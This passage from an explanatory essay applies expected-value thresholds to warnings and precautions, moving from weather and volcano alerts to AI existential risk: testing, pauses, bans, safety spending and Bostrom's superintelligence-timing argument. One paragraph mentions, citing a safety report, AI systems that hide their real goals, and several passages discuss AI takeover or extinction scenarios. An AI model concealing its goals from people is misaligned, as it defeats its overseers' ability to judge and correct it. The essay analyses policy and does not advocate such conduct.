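Suppose a false alarm costs the warner K units of credibility. The condition for acting becomes

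p × r × L > C + (1 − p) × K

If K is 5, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 1% to about 5.7%. The reader whose estimate is 10.9% should still act, but has less room for error.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) studies weather warnings whose users comply less often when there are more false alarms. With such users, a forecaster can sometimes protect more people by issuing fewer warnings. Suppose ten storms are coming. A cautious forecaster warns of nine of them, but gives so many false alarms that only 30% of people respond, so her warnings protect the average person in about 2.7 of the ten storms. A forecaster who waits for stronger evidence warns of only six, but 80% of people respond, so his warnings protect the average person in about 4.8.

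Failing to warn people of a disaster also damages trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) describes lasting criticism of officials who failed to warn people before deadly eruptions in Colombia, Japan and New Zealand. By contrast, it reports that people later judged the 1976 evacuation around the volcano La Soufrière justified, although no major eruption followed. The paper suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk rather than as predictions, so that an alert doesn't look like a mistake if no eruption follows.

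The people who issue warnings may also have different interests from those who receive them, as *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* points out. An official who would be blamed for a false alarm may wait too long. An organisation that raises money by warning people has an incentive to warn too soon.

People may also discount AI warnings because they are stated as probabilities. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI would kill or enslave people or otherwise make normal life impossible. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) thinks that such calm, qualified language makes it hard to believe the speaker is really afraid. If no such catastrophe happens by November 2027, that will be only weak evidence against Shlegeris's estimate, but many people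 will probably remember his warning as a false alarm.

Precautions can also do harm directly, as the 1976 swine flu vaccine did, and warnings about the future can draw attention from existing harm. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that when the heads of AI companies talk about extinction, they avoid discussing military AI and the effects of data centres. But Lennard also reports that opposition to data centres was growing when they gave their warnings in September, so attention to one danger doesn't always reduce attention to the other.

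*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a more careful version of this argument. According to this version, AI could threaten our existence only through human failings, and we already have other reasons to correct those failings, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. The last step is doubtful because correcting those failings might remove only half the risk, and the other half could still be far above the threshold.

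### Cheap steps and drastic ones

Because the threshold depends on the precaution, a reader can doubt a warning and still have reason to take some precautions. The next table applies the two earlier estimates to three possible responses to AI, again with invented costs and benefits and a loss of 1,000.

| Response | Cost | Share of loss averted | Threshold | At 0.6% | At 10.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
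| Test AI systems and report incidents | 0.1 | 2% | 0.5% | Act | Act |
| Pause development briefly | 1 | 10% | 1% | Don't act | Act |
| Ban advanced AI worldwide for good | 100 | 80% | 12.5% | Don't act | Don't act |

An action can pass its threshold and still be worse than an alternative. If the ban would avert 95% of the loss, its threshold would fall to 10.5%, and the reader at 10.9% could justify it. But her expected net gain would be only 3.6 from the ban and 9.9 from the pause, so she should still prefer the pause.

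Testing and reporting also produce evidence. Suppose testers find something that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The reader whose estimate was 0.6% would raise it to 5.7%, and a pause would then make sense to her too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) therefore recommends rules that help governments and researchers learn about risks before they settle on more substantial regulation. A government can also drop such rules if they prove unnecessary.

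Cheap steps may not be enough if the danger develops quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma". If AI advances very fast and systems hide their real goals, governments that wait for clear evidence may have too little time to prepare, but if they prepare early, they may waste resources on a danger that never comes. Sarma and colleagues recommend building technical expertise and monitoring capacity, which are useful in many scenarios, but admit that many such preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right.

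A lack of consensus that a risk exists doesn't make its probability zero, and a small probability of an enormous loss can outweigh a certain but modest benefit. Opponents of regulation think the benefits it would prevent are more certain than the danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now, because AI brings certain benefits and there is no consensus that the risk exists.

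In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones argues for spending much more on AI safety without assuming that disaster is likely. The US government typically values a life at $10 million when it sets safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Spending 1% of output each year for twenty years would cost roughly $17,000 per person, so it would be worthwhile if it removed about a sixth of that risk.

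Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions (Gilson, 2026). The best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of output, but in about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not have reduced it. The high average supports spending more, and the zero results are a reason to find out early whether the spending works.

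Stopping AI development is a much bigger step. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares the mistakes a country could make when deciding whether to join a treaty that halts AI development. Wrongly refusing could lead to human extinction, while wrongly joining would mean giving up economic, medical and military benefits and possibly falling behind countries that ignore the treaty.

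Bostrom, whose early warnings are among the best known, now puts more weight on the benefits of superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 if it cured ageing. Building it then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the limit is about 33%.

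These limits apply to a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. Delay is easier to justify. If people have 40 years left on average and the same risk of death every year, about 2.5% of them die during a one-year delay. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to below about 18%. Bostrom finds that short delays are often best, although he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

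The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that Bostrom counts only people alive today, whereas much of his earlier work emphasised the vast number who might live in the future. Bostrom states this limit, but leaving out future people makes L far smaller. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a thousand-year life. He thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

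Calculations that include future welfare don't settle the matter either. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask what one-off risk of extinction a planner should accept for much faster economic growth. Their answer depends mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. The limit is about 0.28% on their preferred assumptions, but it ranges from about one in 87,000 if the benefit shrinks faster to 45% if it shrinks more slowly. They caution that economists have little experience in applying these welfare measures to extinction.

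The success of a pause also depends on its timing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that wants to keep its monthly risk below a fixed ceiling without losing its lead over rivals. The pause has to begin before the risk exceeds the ceiling, last long enough to make later development safer, and end before the lead runs out. In one scenario, a twelve-month pause is too short if the developer then returns to its usual share of safety work.
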